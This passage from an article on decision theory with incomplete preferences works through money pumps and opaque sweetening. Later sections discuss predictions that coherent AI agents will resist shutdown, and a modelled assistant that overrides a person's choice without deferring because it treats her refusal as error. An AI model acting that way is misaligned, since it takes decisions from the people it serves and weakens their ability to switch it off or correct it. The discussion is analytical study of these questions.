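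Rabinowicz instead attacks rational decomposition, with an example that fits the careers exactly. Suppose a person is undecided between several complete rankings. Trading L+ for C is right on a ranking that gives meaning a weight of 0.6, and trading C for L is right on one that gives it a weight of 0.4. Neither trade seems irrational, but making both is, because L+ is better than L on every ranking. Gustafsson answers that the example depends on assessing each trade as though it were the last. Rabinowicz suggested changing it so that the person wrongly expects to stop at C. Gustafsson's main reply, which also applies to this version, is that people choose one step at a time and cannot work out where to stop from a requirement that only the whole sequence violates.

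That is a reasonable demand, but a defender of gaps can meet it by saying that the second trade was the mistake. On this view, someone who has traded L+ for the clarinet should refuse to trade the clarinet for L, because she gave up L+. Gustafsson considers an argument for this view. The person assumes that her first trade was rational, which it could have been only if she was going to keep the clarinet, so she must keep it now. Gustafsson objects that L+ is no longer available and that giving it up is a sunk cost. He adds that she should regret the first trade and not the second, since in the second she gave up only the clarinet, which she does not prefer to L.

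The argument therefore depends mostly on separability. If an option a person has passed up can matter to her later choice, she can safely trade L+ for C. Otherwise, the case for precaution is strong, and the four-offer pump follows from it.

### Incomplete or indeterminate preferences

Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) distinguishes two readings of the choice between law and the clarinet. On the first, a rational person may have incomplete preferences. On the second, her preferences must be complete, but it may be indeterminate what they are. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails on the first reading and works on the second.

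To see the difference, suppose someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z but does not prefer X to Z. A trader could try the scheme that worked on the actor, offering her a slightly worse version of X, then Y, then Z. That scheme depends on her exchanging X for Z at the last step. If she has a gap between X and Z, she need not do so, and the reasoning that led the actor to accept the first offer does not get started. Now suppose instead that her preferences are complete but it is indeterminate how X and Z compare. However we make her preferences precise, she prefers X to Z, as transitivity requires, or she is indifferent, or she prefers Z to X. In the last two cases she has complete preferences that violate transitivity, and the argument needs to deal only with violations of that kind.

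In his 2022 book, Gustafsson takes up completeness before transitivity. He can then set aside violations of transitivity that involve gaps, because he has already argued that gaps are irrational. If the argument for completeness fails, the argument for transitivity covers fewer cases.

Adopting Broome's vagueness view would not protect the person from the money pump for preference gaps. On that view, it is indeterminate whether trading L+ for C is a mistake, and whether trading C for L is, but L is definitely worse than L+. Someone who may take any option that is not definitely worse than the one she has can still make both trades and end up definitely worse off.

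### Planning ahead and keeping to the plan

A natural response is to consider the whole sequence before making any trade. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection to the standard pump for cyclic preferences, in which the victim treats each choice as her last. In the pump for incomplete preferences, a person can see that her three possible plans end in L+, C and L. She rejects the plan that ends in L because she prefers L+, and she may follow either of the others.

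The objection is right about the standard pump, but Gustafsson assumes in his later pumps that the person knows the whole decision tree and forgets nothing. Under separability, she can remember L+, but that memory must not affect her choice between C and L.

Planning alone does not protect her either. She might choose the plan that ends in C, make the first trade, and then reconsider. Maximality would now permit L, since her only alternative is C. Gustafsson uses the term *naive choice* for adopting a good plan without asking whether one will keep to it. To be safe, she must either predict what she will do and take precautions, or carry out the plan because she adopted it. Edward McClennen defended the second approach, known as *resolute choice*.

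Resolute choice is much easier to defend for gaps than for cycles. To keep her pay, the actor has to refuse bookkeeping at the last step, although she prefers it to acting. The person with gaps never has to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences contain no cycle and the tree is finite. Some outcome in the tree is then maximal, and she can adopt a plan that leads to it. Any other outcome she could reach at a later step was already in the original tree, so she does not prefer it to the one she planned.

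In the four-offer pump, the maximal outcomes are L+ and C. She can decline all four offers and keep L+, or decline the first two and take the clarinet (C). Neither plan makes her give up any of the raise for nothing.

A person can accept that L is the same outcome however she comes by it, and still refuse it because her plan was to keep the clarinet. She does not need to justify her resolve by claiming that taking L after giving up L+ is a different and worse outcome than simply having L. Gustafsson objects to that claim because, if we could divide outcomes as finely as we liked, any sequence of choices would come out rational. He allows us to distinguish two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other, and he thinks it is irrational to care about what one could have had.

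Gustafsson would reply that this lets a sunk cost influence her. That is ordinarily a mistake because it makes a person choose one option when she now prefers another. Someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive, for example, gives up a better evening. But the clarinettist gives up nothing she prefers when she refuses L, and keeping to her plan guarantees that she won't end up with less than she could have had. It is hard to see why rationality should forbid a policy that has this benefit and, by her own standards, no disadvantage.

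The policy does have one awkward implication. Suppose two clarinettists have the same values and are both offered L, but only one of them gave up L+ to take up the clarinet. The policy forbids only that one to accept. The status-quo rule faces a similar complaint, but the policy's different treatment of the two is better justified, because accepting L would complete a sure loss only for the one who gave up L+.

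### The status-quo rule misses a gain

The status-quo rule, which lets a person switch only to something she strictly prefers, blocks the pump at the first trade. Someone with L+ refuses the clarinet and so is never offered L.

But suppose she has L, and a trader will offer her C and then, if she accepts, L+. The rule makes her refuse C because she has a gap between C and L. The trader gains nothing from her refusal, so this isn't exploitation in the usual sense, but she stays in law without the raise, which is worse for her than the L+ she could have had through two permissible trades.

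Looking ahead does not help while she applies the rule at each step. If she took the clarinet, the rule would make her keep it when the trader offered L+, since she also has a gap between the clarinet and L+. She would therefore expect the first trade to leave her with the clarinet, which she does not prefer to L, and would refuse it. The rule gives the right answer only if she applies it to whole plans. Making both trades ends in L+, which she prefers to L, but to carry out that plan she has to trade the clarinet for L+, which the step-by-step rule forbids.

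### Remembering what one turned down

Another rule, which relies directly on memory, forbids taking an option that is worse than one the person earlier turned down. She can trade L+ for C but cannot then trade C for L, because L is worse than L+, which she has turned down. Unlike the status-quo rule, this rule leaves her free to change careers.

This rule alone can let someone miss a gain. If she has L and refuses C, she has not turned down L+, because nobody has offered it yet. She should therefore also avoid settling for anything worse than an outcome she knows she can reach by a plan of her own. Staying in law without the raise is worse than making both trades, so this second rule requires her to start on a plan that ends in something she does not consider worse than L+. It works only if she foresees the second offer. If she does not, she may unknowingly give up the raise because she lacks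 information, but her preferences are not at fault.

The memory rule also fails when chance removes an option. Suppose the person gives up L+ to join an orchestra, and the orchestra unexpectedly closes. Her remaining options, law without the raise and busking, are both worse than L+, so the rule forbids them and leaves her no permitted option. She should compare only what she can still achieve with what her choices alone have put out of reach. With this change, the rule becomes resolute choice again, with plans that include what to do if things go wrong.

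### Does the rule complete her preferences?

After trading L+ for C, the person must refuse L, just as someone who preferred C to L would. Each time she turns down an option, the rule excludes more options that she could have chosen before. A critic can therefore claim that she is completing her preferences piece by piece, which is what the rule was meant to avoid. An observer who saw only these two choices could indeed explain them by a complete ranking with the clarinet first, L+ second and L third.

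Following the memory rule is not equivalent to having complete preferences, however. Suppose that after she trades L+ for C, the trader offers her either L+ again or the clarinet with a small raise (C+). She strictly prefers C+ to C, but has a gap between C+ and L+. The rule permits her to take L+, which is not worse than anything she has turned down. Someone with complete and transitive preferences could not make both choices. If she chose C over L+, she would have to like C at least as much as L+, and since she prefers C+ to C, she would have to prefer C+ to L+.

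The rule therefore excludes only options that are worse than something the person has given up, and it leaves gaps in the ranking of the others. Two people with the same preferences may face different exclusions because they have turned down different things, whereas completing their preferences would give each of them a definite ranking before any trade began. The critic's claim has more force for someone with a long memory who turns down many different options. Her remaining freedom might then shrink a good deal, but that would be because she has had better alternatives, not because she has decided how much security a point of meaning is worth.

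### Coherence arguments about AI

The same dispute has arisen over how advanced AI systems will behave. Some writers on AI safety have argued, citing "coherence theorems", that any agent that does not act as though it were maximising expected utility will sometimes do worse than it could by its own standards. They expect advanced systems to avoid such losses, and therefore to be expected-utility maximisers. They often also predict, on this basis, that the systems will pursue goals single-mindedly, gather resources and resist being shut down.

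None of the theorems usually cited shows that incomplete preferences expose an agent to exploitation or sure loss. The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy certain axioms, including completeness. It is not about losses or exploitation. Savage's theorem has the same form. Dutch-book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominance, where one strategy does at least as well as another in all circumstances and better in some, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

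Money-pump arguments come closer, but they rest on premises such as separability, so they are not theorems about all agents. They also concern what rationality requires, while the prediction is about what engineers will build. An AI system with gaps in its preferences suffers no sure loss from them if it plans ahead and keeps to its plans, so avoiding losses gives it no reason to become an expected-utility maximiser.

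Defenders of the prediction base a reply on the missed gain. They picture an agent with gaps as a committee whose members have different utility functions and can each veto a trade. In the career example, one member gives meaning a weight of 0.4 and another gives it 0.6. The agent has L, and the first member vetoes the trade to C because it would lower that member's score from 6.4 to 5.4. If both members know that L+ is the next offer, they gain by agreeing beforehand to make both trades. The first member's score then rises from 6.4 to 6.7 and the second's from 5.6 to 5.8. Defenders argue that members will keep making such agreements, sometimes to accept a trade with a certain probability, until the committee behaves as if it had a single utility function.

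This shows that an agent that vetoes trades one at a time has a reason to change. But it may only need to start comparing whole plans. It would then make both trades without agreeing to rank C above L on other occasions, and the contract would bring no further improvement.

The defenders answer that real agents rarely know what offers are coming. Suppose the agent thinks that after it takes C, there is only a 50% chance of an offer of L+. If it would accept that offer, taking C amounts to an even chance of C or L+. At a weight of 0.4, this scores (5.4 + 6.7)/2 = 6.05, compared with 6.4 for keeping L. At 0.6, it scores (6.6 + 5.8)/2 = 6.2, compared with 5.6 for keeping L. Each plan scores higher at one of the weights, so the agent has a preference gap between them and neither is a mistake. Taking C becomes strictly better than keeping L only when the chance of the offer exceeds about 77%.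 The agent can therefore still plan ahead under uncertainty, provided it can assign probabilities to the offers and compare the resulting lotteries.

A more limited version of the defenders' argument survives. Some agents cannot look ahead, and a designer who can may want to fix their choices in advance. Whether that helps depends on which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between L and C. In one possible situation, choosing C leads to an offer of L+, and in the other, choosing L leads to an offer of C+. The agent misses a sure gain if it chooses L in the first situation or C in the second. If the situations are equally likely and it chooses L with probability *p*, the chance of a missed gain is

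0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

Fixing *p* at any value makes no difference. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, the designer can reduce the chance of a missed gain to 0.4 by making the agent always choose C. This also changes how often the agent ends up in law, for reasons unrelated to the relative merits of the careers. Only giving the agent foresight would remove the remaining 0.4 chance.

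Some researchers hope to make AI systems safer by deliberately leaving gaps in their preferences. A system with no preference about when people shut it down might not try to stop them. Because the coherence argument fails, gaps alone would not make such a system exploitable. But the gaps might not last. Turning a gap into a preference need not lead the system to do anything it currently disprefers, so it may have no reason to resist the change.

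### What an avoidable loss establishes

According to Rabinowicz, exploitation arguments aim to show that someone who violates a constraint can face a decision problem in which she will act to her guaranteed disadvantage, even though the bookie knows no more than she does. The pump from L+ to C to L does not show this, because the person might lose but might also keep L+ or end up with the clarinet, and she can ensure one of these two outcomes by planning.

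The money pump does show that maximality, applied to each trade in isolation, permits a person to make a sequence of choices that she would reject as a whole. She can avoid this by applying maximality to plans and carrying out the plan she chooses. This is more demanding than the original rule, because she must anticipate later offers, keep track of what she has given up and stick to decisions that her preferences do not require.

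Completing her preferences would also protect her, and with less effort. If she settled on a weight of 0.5, L+ would come first and C and L would tie. She would refuse to trade L+ for the clarinet, and if she started with L, she would accept both trades that lead to L+. Adopting a single weight may well be worthwhile for someone who faces many small trades and has little time to plan. But it would also rule out the clarinet when L+ is available, which nothing in her values does. In choosing a career, that is a lot to give up just to be safe from a trader she can already outwit.

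Even if Gustafsson's premises are all true and rationality does require completeness, it doesn't follow that one of the careers was better all along. Thoma makes a similar point about economists who try to measure people's welfare, arguing that it is a fallacy to conclude that people's true welfare is precise, even if the theory of choice requires them to adopt precise preferences. The requirement also wouldn't tell the person which preferences to adopt, since any single weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would protect her equally well. At 0.45 she would become a lawyer with the raise, and at 0.55 a clarinettist.

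## Choosing when outcomes are both uncertain and unranked

A person choosing a career rarely knows how it will turn out, so she often has to choose between gambles whose possible results she cannot rank. Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) introduced a puzzle about such choices that philosophers call *opaque sweetening*. In one version, a fair coin decides which of two sealed envelopes holds the law contract and which the clarinet contract. A small raise then goes into the left envelope, whichever contract it holds. The person may take one envelope but may not look inside first.

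Let C+ be the clarinet with the raise, which scores 9 for meaning and 3.5 for security.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | L+ | C+ |
| Right envelope | C | L |

If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between L+ and C, and as before neither ranks above the other. If it landed tails, C+ and L are also unranked, because C+ scores lower than L at a weight of 0.4 (5.7 against 6.4) and higher at 0.6 (6.8 against 5.6). But the left envelope has the higher expected score at every acceptable weight, with 6.2 against 5.9 at 0.4 and 6.3 against 6.1 at 0.6. Must she take the left envelope, or may she take either?

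### Two principles that conflict

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe the puzzle as a conflict between two principles:

- *Stochastic dominance*: a person must prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it gives her at least as great a chance of something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome it gives her a greater chance.
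- *Statewise maximality*: a person need not prefer one gamble to another if, whatever happens, she will not prefer the outcome of the first to the outcome of the second.

Each envelope gives her a one-in-two chance of something at least as good as L, and the same chance of something at least as good as C. Only the left envelope can give her anything as good as L+ or C+, so stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the left envelope. Statewise maximality permits her to take either, because however the coin landed, she does not prefer what is in the left envelope to what is in the right one. The principles cannot conflict when preferences are complete, because if she does not prefer one gamble's outcome in any state, the other gamble's outcome is then at least as good in every state.

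Hare gives arguments on both sides but leans towards the view that you are required to take the left envelope. Ralf Bader defends this view in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), and Francis and Gustafsson do too. Miriam Schoenfield holds that either envelope is permissible. Bales, Cohen and Handfield agree with her in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, where they call their version of statewise maximality "Competitiveness".

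Lederman explains, crediting Russell, that the usual definition of stochastic dominance given above goes wrong in some cases with gaps. Suppose a dream job scores 9 for meaning and 8 for security, and unemployment scores zero for both. One gamble gives a 70% chance of the dream job and a 30% chance of unemployment. The other gives equal chances of the dream job, law and the clarinet. The chance of something at least as good as law is 70% for the first gamble and two-thirds for the second, and the chances are the same for something at least as good as the clarinet. The first gamble therefore dominates by the usual definition, although it risks unemployment and has a much lower expected score at every acceptable weight.

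The repair is to divide both gambles into portions of probability and pair them off. One gamble dominates the other if the portions can be paired so that each of its portions is at least as preferred as its partner and at least one is strictly preferred. The gamble that risks unemployment does not dominate, because no such pairing exists. The left envelope still dominates, because L+ pairs with L and C+ pairs with C.

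### Why either envelope might be permissible

If the person could look inside the envelopes, she would not prefer the contents of the left one. She already knows this, and it seems permissible for her to adopt now an attitude she knows she would have with full information.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that people cannot always adopt in advance the attitudes they know they would have if informed. Suppose someone will be a lawyer either way and can choose to receive a raise if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails. She knows that she will not be indifferent once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent now. Adopting only the attitudes that bear on which option to choose does not avoid the problem. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that her informed self would rank not betting below one of the bets, but she should still not bet if the odds are bad enough.

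These examples show that such deference has limits, but not that it fails for the envelopes. A defender might say that lacking a preference is one of the attitudes a person may always adopt in advance. That assumption is safe when preferences are complete, but only because someone who never prefers the left envelope's contents must then find the right envelope's at least as good. When her preferences have gaps, she makes no such judgment, so cases with complete preferences lend little support to deference here.

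Schoenfield argues that a person choosing between gambles cares about the outcome she will get, and she is certain that the left envelope will not give her one she prefers to what is in the right. In Schoenfield's view, requiring her to take the left envelope amounts to an "expected-value fetish". Bader answers that stochastic dominance, which makes no use of expected values, is enough to require taking the left envelope.

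Francis and Gustafsson accept that outcomes are what matter, but argue that Schoenfield's reasoning leads too far. It treats a state as neutral when the person prefers neither outcome in it. If so, a gamble that gives a preferred outcome in one state and is neutral in the others should be preferred overall. Consider three gambles that depend on three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
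|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | L+ | C | L |
| Gamble 2 | L | L+ | C |
| Gamble 3 | C | L | L+ |

Gamble 1 has a better outcome than gamble 2 in state 1, and their outcomes are unranked in the other two states. Gamble 2 compares with gamble 3 in the same way, as does gamble 3 with gamble 1. The reasoning therefore produces a cycle of strict preference among gambles that offer the same chances of the same careers.

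Statewise maximality does not produce the cycle, because it only permits a lack of preference. Its defenders could therefore keep it and reject the stronger principle. But they would have to explain why a gap in one state counts as neutral when that makes a choice permissible, but not when that would make the choice depend on another state. Bales and colleagues find a similar strong principle at least as plausible as ordinary dominance reasoning, though they rely only on the weaker one. Their strong principle requires cyclic choices when applied to each pair of gambles in the table.

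### Reasons for taking the left envelope

Hare's simplest argument is that the raise counts in favour of the left envelope and nothing counts in favour of the right. Francis and Gustafsson develop this idea by looking at each good separately. The right envelope offers 5 more points of meaning on heads, and the left offers 5 more on tails, so meaning favours neither. The left envelope offers 5.5 more points of security on heads, and the right offers only 4.5 more on tails, so security favours the left. Taken together, the goods she cares about favour the left envelope.

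Bales and colleagues object to dividing outcomes into parts. They imagine someone who has lost everything in a fire and receives two boxes from a charity. A coin toss decides which box holds a voucher for a suit shop and which holds a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher is in the left box, and both boxes also contain a suit. The recipient would much rather have a suit and the casual voucher than any outcome with the suit-shop voucher.

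The two boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, so counting the parts favours the right box because of the dollar. But only the left box offers a chance of the excellent combination, so the recipient should take it. The example shows that we cannot just count parts when the value of one depends on which others come with it. It is a weaker objection to the argument about the envelopes, where a point of security is worth the same whatever the level of meaning. It is no objection to stochastic dominance, because the right box does not dominate the left.

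Hare also compares the puzzle with a case in which a coin flip determines which contract is in a single envelope. The person can take the envelope with or without the raise, and obviously she should take the raise. Taking it gives her L+ or C+, and declining it gives her L or C, with the same chances as in the two-envelope case. If those chances determine what is permissible, she must also take the left envelope in the two-envelope case.

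Bales and colleagues reply that with a single envelope, taking the raise gives her something better however the coin lands, and that this explains our judgment. The judgment therefore holds even if the odds change, so she should still take the raise if the envelope holds the law contract only when a die lands on six. But with two envelopes, if the left one holds the law contract only when a die lands on six, Hare's preferred theory, *prospectism*, permits her to take either. Prospectism permits any option that has the highest expected utility on some way of completing her preferences.

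This difference seems right, because the envelopes now differ in their chances of each career as well as in salary. She will probably become a clarinettist if she takes the left one and a lawyer if she takes the right, and she has a gap between those careers. The reasoning also doesn't depend on perfectly even odds, as Bales and colleagues suggest. If her completions are the rankings given by the acceptable weights, the left envelope has the higher expected score on every completion as long as its chance of holding the law contract is between 35% and 60%.

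Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* raises a different problem for statewise maximality, which arises even when each gamble involves only one good. Suppose a music teacher can choose between two gambles on the same fair coin. In the first, she loses 2 points of security on heads and gains 2 on tails. In the second, she loses 2 points of meaning on heads and gains 2.5 on tails. If she values each good in proportion to its amount and is risk-neutral, the security gamble is worth nothing to her and the meaning gamble is worth a quarter of a point of meaning, so she should prefer the meaning gamble. But she doesn't rank the two losses against each other, or the two gains, so statewise maximality permits her to choose the security gamble.

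Hare's other theory, *deferentialism*, was meant to develop the case for permitting either envelope. It lets a person evaluate each state by a different completion of her preferences. She can justify taking the right envelope by giving meaning a weight of 0.6 on heads and 0.4 on tails, so that the right envelope averages 6.5 and the left 5.75. But as Lederman shows, this also lets people refuse excellent bets on a single good. The chooser could refuse an even chance of gaining 1.4 points of security or losing 1, by giving security a weight of 0.4 for the gain and 0.6 for the loss.

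### Does it matter which side of the coin brings which career?

We can argue more directly for the left envelope by swapping the contents of the right one, so that it holds L on heads and C on tails. The left envelope then holds something better whichever way the coin lands. If the person is indifferent between the right envelope before and after the swap, transitivity requires her to prefer the left envelope to the original right one.

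Doody points out in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that someone attracted to statewise maximality has a reason to deny this indifference. Before the swap, she knows she has no preference between the envelopes' actual contents, but afterwards she knows the left one contains something better. Statewise maximality depends on how outcomes compare in the same state, so swapping them can matter even if it leaves every probability unchanged.

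Francis and Gustafsson therefore argue for the indifference instead of assuming it. They use transitivity and the *sure-thing principle*, which tells a person to ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. They also assume that she does not care which side of a fair coin brings which of two outcomes when one is at least as good as the other in every respect. Unemployment (U) is worse than law and the clarinet in both meaning and security, so she does not care whether heads brings law and tails unemployment, or the reverse. The same is true of the clarinet and unemployment. Now take four gambles over three equally likely states:

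| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | L | C | U |
| Gamble 2 | U | C | L |
| Gamble 3 | C | U | L |
| Gamble 4 | C | L | U |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping unemployment with one of the careers, so she is indifferent between adjacent gambles. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These have the same outcome in state 3, so she can ignore that state. The two gambles then differ only by swapping law and the clarinet between two equally likely states, and she must be indifferent to that swap too. She must therefore prefer the left envelope.

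An opponent could reject transitivity or the sure-thing principle, both of which have critics. Rejecting the assumption about unemployment would be harder, because it would mean that the agent cares whether heads or tails brings the job, even though nothing about the coin matters to her and she easily ranks the job above unemployment.

Doody reaches the same conclusion about the envelopes by a similar route, but then describes a case that makes it less comfortable. Suppose the person can pay a fee worth 0.05 points of security to be sure of the left envelope. If she doesn't pay, a die gives her the left envelope for free unless it lands on 1, in which case she gets the right one. Five times out of six, the die gives her a better result than paying. The rest of the time, the two results are unranked. Yet paying has the higher expected score at every acceptable weight, because it lowers security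 by 0.05 points, while the die lowers it by an average of 0.5/6, or about 0.083.

Doody finds it hard to see how she could be required to pay when the die is never worse and probably better. But he shows that denying this requirement conflicts with transitivity and other plausible principles. Those who judge gambles by the chances of their outcomes can reply that she is buying insurance. People reasonably pay a small premium to avoid a one-in-six chance of a much larger loss, although most would have done better without it. The comparison is imperfect because, if the die lands on 1, her outcome is different from the one she would have had by paying, but not worse overall. But if the arguments for the left envelope succeed, she has already accepted that a gamble can be better without being better in any state.

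### Lederman's impossibility result

The left envelope can at least give the person something she prefers to a possible result of taking the right one, since L+ is better than L and C+ is better than C. Preferring the left envelope therefore satisfies Lederman's principle of *Negative Dominance*, which came up in the discussion of music teaching. The principle requires that anyone who prefers one gamble to another also prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. When preferences are complete, this is hardly controversial, because it means only that a gamble cannot be better than another if its best outcome is no better than the other's worst.

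*Independence* requires that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble never changes how the two compare. Suppose a person gets gamble X if a coin lands heads and gamble Z if it lands tails. Under independence, replacing X with Y improves her prospects exactly when Y is better than X on its own.

Lederman shows that the two axioms conflict for someone whose preferences have gaps of a common kind. His example is Mira, who loves matchsticks and marbles. She would not prefer to gain four of one and lose two of the other, whichever way round, but she has no preference for keeping what she has either. She values each good in proportion to its number and is neutral about risk. A coin toss would give her four matchsticks and cost her two marbles on heads, and give her four marbles and cost her two matchsticks on tails. Writing changes in matchsticks first and marbles second, the argument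 runs as follows:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks leaves her no better or worse off on average, so she is indifferent between that gamble and what she has. The same goes for four marbles.
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a gamble with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Improve two of these outcomes, by adding four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). She prefers the improved gamble to what she has.
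4. Two of its outcomes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), include four marbles. An even chance of either is worth the same to her as (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, −4) or (4, 0) is worth the same as (4, −2).
5. By Independence, the improved gamble is therefore worth the same as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the coin toss. So she must prefer the toss to what she has.

Negative Dominance forbids this preference, because neither result of the toss is better than what she has. Lederman also proves versions of the argument that don't assume perfect neutrality about risk, in which extra units of a good matter less and less or the person dislikes risk, so long as her preferences still satisfy Independence.

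The toss between the clarinet and law with the raise poses the same problem. If the person prefers this toss to music teaching because she ranks gambles by their expected scores at every weight, she satisfies Independence but must give up Negative Dominance.

Francis and Gustafsson are willing to give it up. They describe a job offer with a choice of two pay packages. One has a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the first package because it offers more of both on average, even if she does not prefer it to either outcome of the second taken alone.

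Lederman finds such preferences stranger. Mira cannot choose between keeping what she has and either of the two trades. Yet if someone offers her a coin toss to decide between the trades, she must prefer the toss to keeping what she has, even though she has no liking for coin tosses and will end up with one of those same trades. She would have to care about some feature of the gamble as a whole, beyond how good its prizes are.

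Two views make this less strange. On a view like Broome's, the toss might be definitely better than what Mira has even though neither trade is definitely better. On Levi's rule, music teaching is already impermissible when the clarinet and law with the raise are both available, so it is unsurprising that a toss between them also rules it out. Lederman is unconvinced by the second explanation because he finds it implausible that an option permissible in each pairwise choice becomes impermissible when all three are available.

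The other response is to keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman shows that this is consistent with stochastic dominance, and with valuing a gamble at its average whenever the person can rank all its possible outcomes. Someone who responds this way can still hold that she must take the left envelope, but she has to reject one of the steps that combine gambles in the argument about Mira. People usually reject Independence because they think it can be rational to dislike risk, but Mira doesn't dislike risk. Lederman knows of no good explanation of why Independence would fail for her, and leaves the choice between the axioms open. Those who accept statewise maximality must already reject Independence, since it too requires taking the left envelope.

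He adds that complete preferences avoid the conflict, which he considers some evidence, but not strong evidence, that rational preferences must be complete. Whether one life is better than another may not depend on how well that ranking extends to gambles.

### What a rule for certain outcomes must add

If a person knows what each option will lead to, her preferences among the outcomes determine which options are maximal. Under uncertainty, she also needs probabilities and a way to extend those preferences to gambles. The following table shows what maximality permits under three ways of extending them. In the middle column, the left envelope has a 40% chance of holding the law contract.

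| How she compares gambles | Envelopes, even odds | Envelopes, 40% | Toss between L+ and C, or music teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| State by state | either | either | either |
| Stochastic dominance alone | left | either | either |
| Expected score at every weight | left | left | toss |

The arguments for stochastic dominance seem strong enough to make it a minimum requirement of rational choice. It requires only probabilities and a ranking of the outcomes, so even someone who rejects numerical scores can use it. But it doesn't settle most choices between gambles, because one gamble rarely dominates the other as it does with the two envelopes.

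Comparing expected scores settles more choices, but the scores must then reflect how much risk the person would accept to get one career instead of another, as well as how she ranks the careers. If we take the square roots of her scores, for example, music teaching comes first at some acceptable weights, and the toss no longer beats it. She therefore has to consider her attitude to risk before she uses expected scores to reject an option that she could keep based on her ranking of outcomes that are certain.

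## How an AI system can learn that two options do not compare

Applying any rule for incomplete rankings requires knowing which pairs of options do not compare. A person choosing her own career can consult her judgment, but an AI system that advises her has to learn her ranking from what she says and does. The usual way of collecting this evidence cannot record that a pair does not compare.

### What a forced choice hides

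To train a language model on human preferences, developers commonly have it write two answers to the same request and ask a human annotator which is better. They use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single score, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If annotators choose each answer half the time, the two answers get the same score.

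A seemingly decisive choice can hide a gap in the chooser's preferences. Wang imagines choosing a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. The same choice would be recorded if he preferred Lisbon, if he could not rank the two and picked arbitrarily, or if he started out unable to rank them and deliberated until he had a preference.

When people show that they cannot choose, developers often discard the evidence. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that a common workaround is to treat an expert's failure to choose as irrationality and discard the comparison. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that builders of alignment datasets also filter out examples on which annotators disagree. Disagreement between annotators is different from a gap in one person's ranking,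 but conflicts of value can cause both, so this filtering probably removes many of the comparisons that would reveal gaps.

### A consistent person who looks noisy

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what a learning system observes when it forces a person to choose between options she cannot rank. They suppose that she has two utility functions, which we can take here to be meaning and security, and that she combines them using a weight when she has to make such a choice. She intends to use the same weight every time, but it varies slightly between occasions because she does not know her own preferences exactly.

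Let *t* be the weight she intends to give meaning and τ the typical size of the variation around it. If τ is small, the probability that she chooses x over y is approximately

Φ( x's lead at weight *t* ÷ (τ × |x's lead in meaning − x's lead in security|) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a lead of zero into a probability of 50% and a large lead into a probability close to 100%. The denominator is the amount of noise in her choice, which is largest when one option is far ahead in meaning and the other in security.

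Suppose the person in the career example intends a weight of 0.5, and her actual weights typically vary from it by 0.05. Nearly all of them then fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Choice | Lead at 0.5 | Difference between leads in meaning and security | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L+ or L | 0.25 | 0.5 | almost 100% |
| L or C | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| L+ or C | 0.25 | 10.5 | 68% |

L+, the legal career with the raise, scores higher than L and C by the same amount. But she almost always chooses L+ over L, while she chooses the clarinet over L+ about a third of the time. A formula that depends only on the difference between two scores cannot fit both results. It will either overstate how often she turns down the raise or understate how often she chooses the clarinet.

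She makes no mistakes here, because every choice follows from a weight her values permit. But her reversals look like errors to a system that models her with a single utility function. Benavoli and colleagues say she appears "bounded-rational", meaning rational only within the limits of her abilities. They add that other ways of settling forced choices have the same effect.

### Whether the assistant defers to her

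This mistake matters because an assistant that treats a person as error-prone has less reason to let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues study this with an *assistance game*, a model developed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The assistant tries to maximize the person's utility, which it has to learn from her choices. It has a new option to propose, and it can carry out the proposal at once, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she either allows the proposal or switches the assistant off and keeps what she has.

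Suppose the person is a clarinettist and the assistant can accept a law contract with the raise on her behalf. If the assistant is certain that her true weight is 0.5, accepting has a value of 6.25 and doing nothing has a value of 6. If it defers to her, it expects a 68% chance that she will accept, which gives an average value of 6.17. It therefore accepts the contract without asking, because it treats her possible refusal as a mistake, even though her values permit her to refuse.

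The result depends on how certain the assistant is. If it thinks her intended weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, accepting still has an average value of 6.25. But she will usually choose the career that suits her weight, so deferring has an average value of about 6.6. Benavoli and colleagues simulated the game with a single utility function, giving assistants 30 noisy preferences from each of 1,000 simulated people. The assistant that used a single best estimate of a person's utility, ignoring its uncertainty, never deferred.

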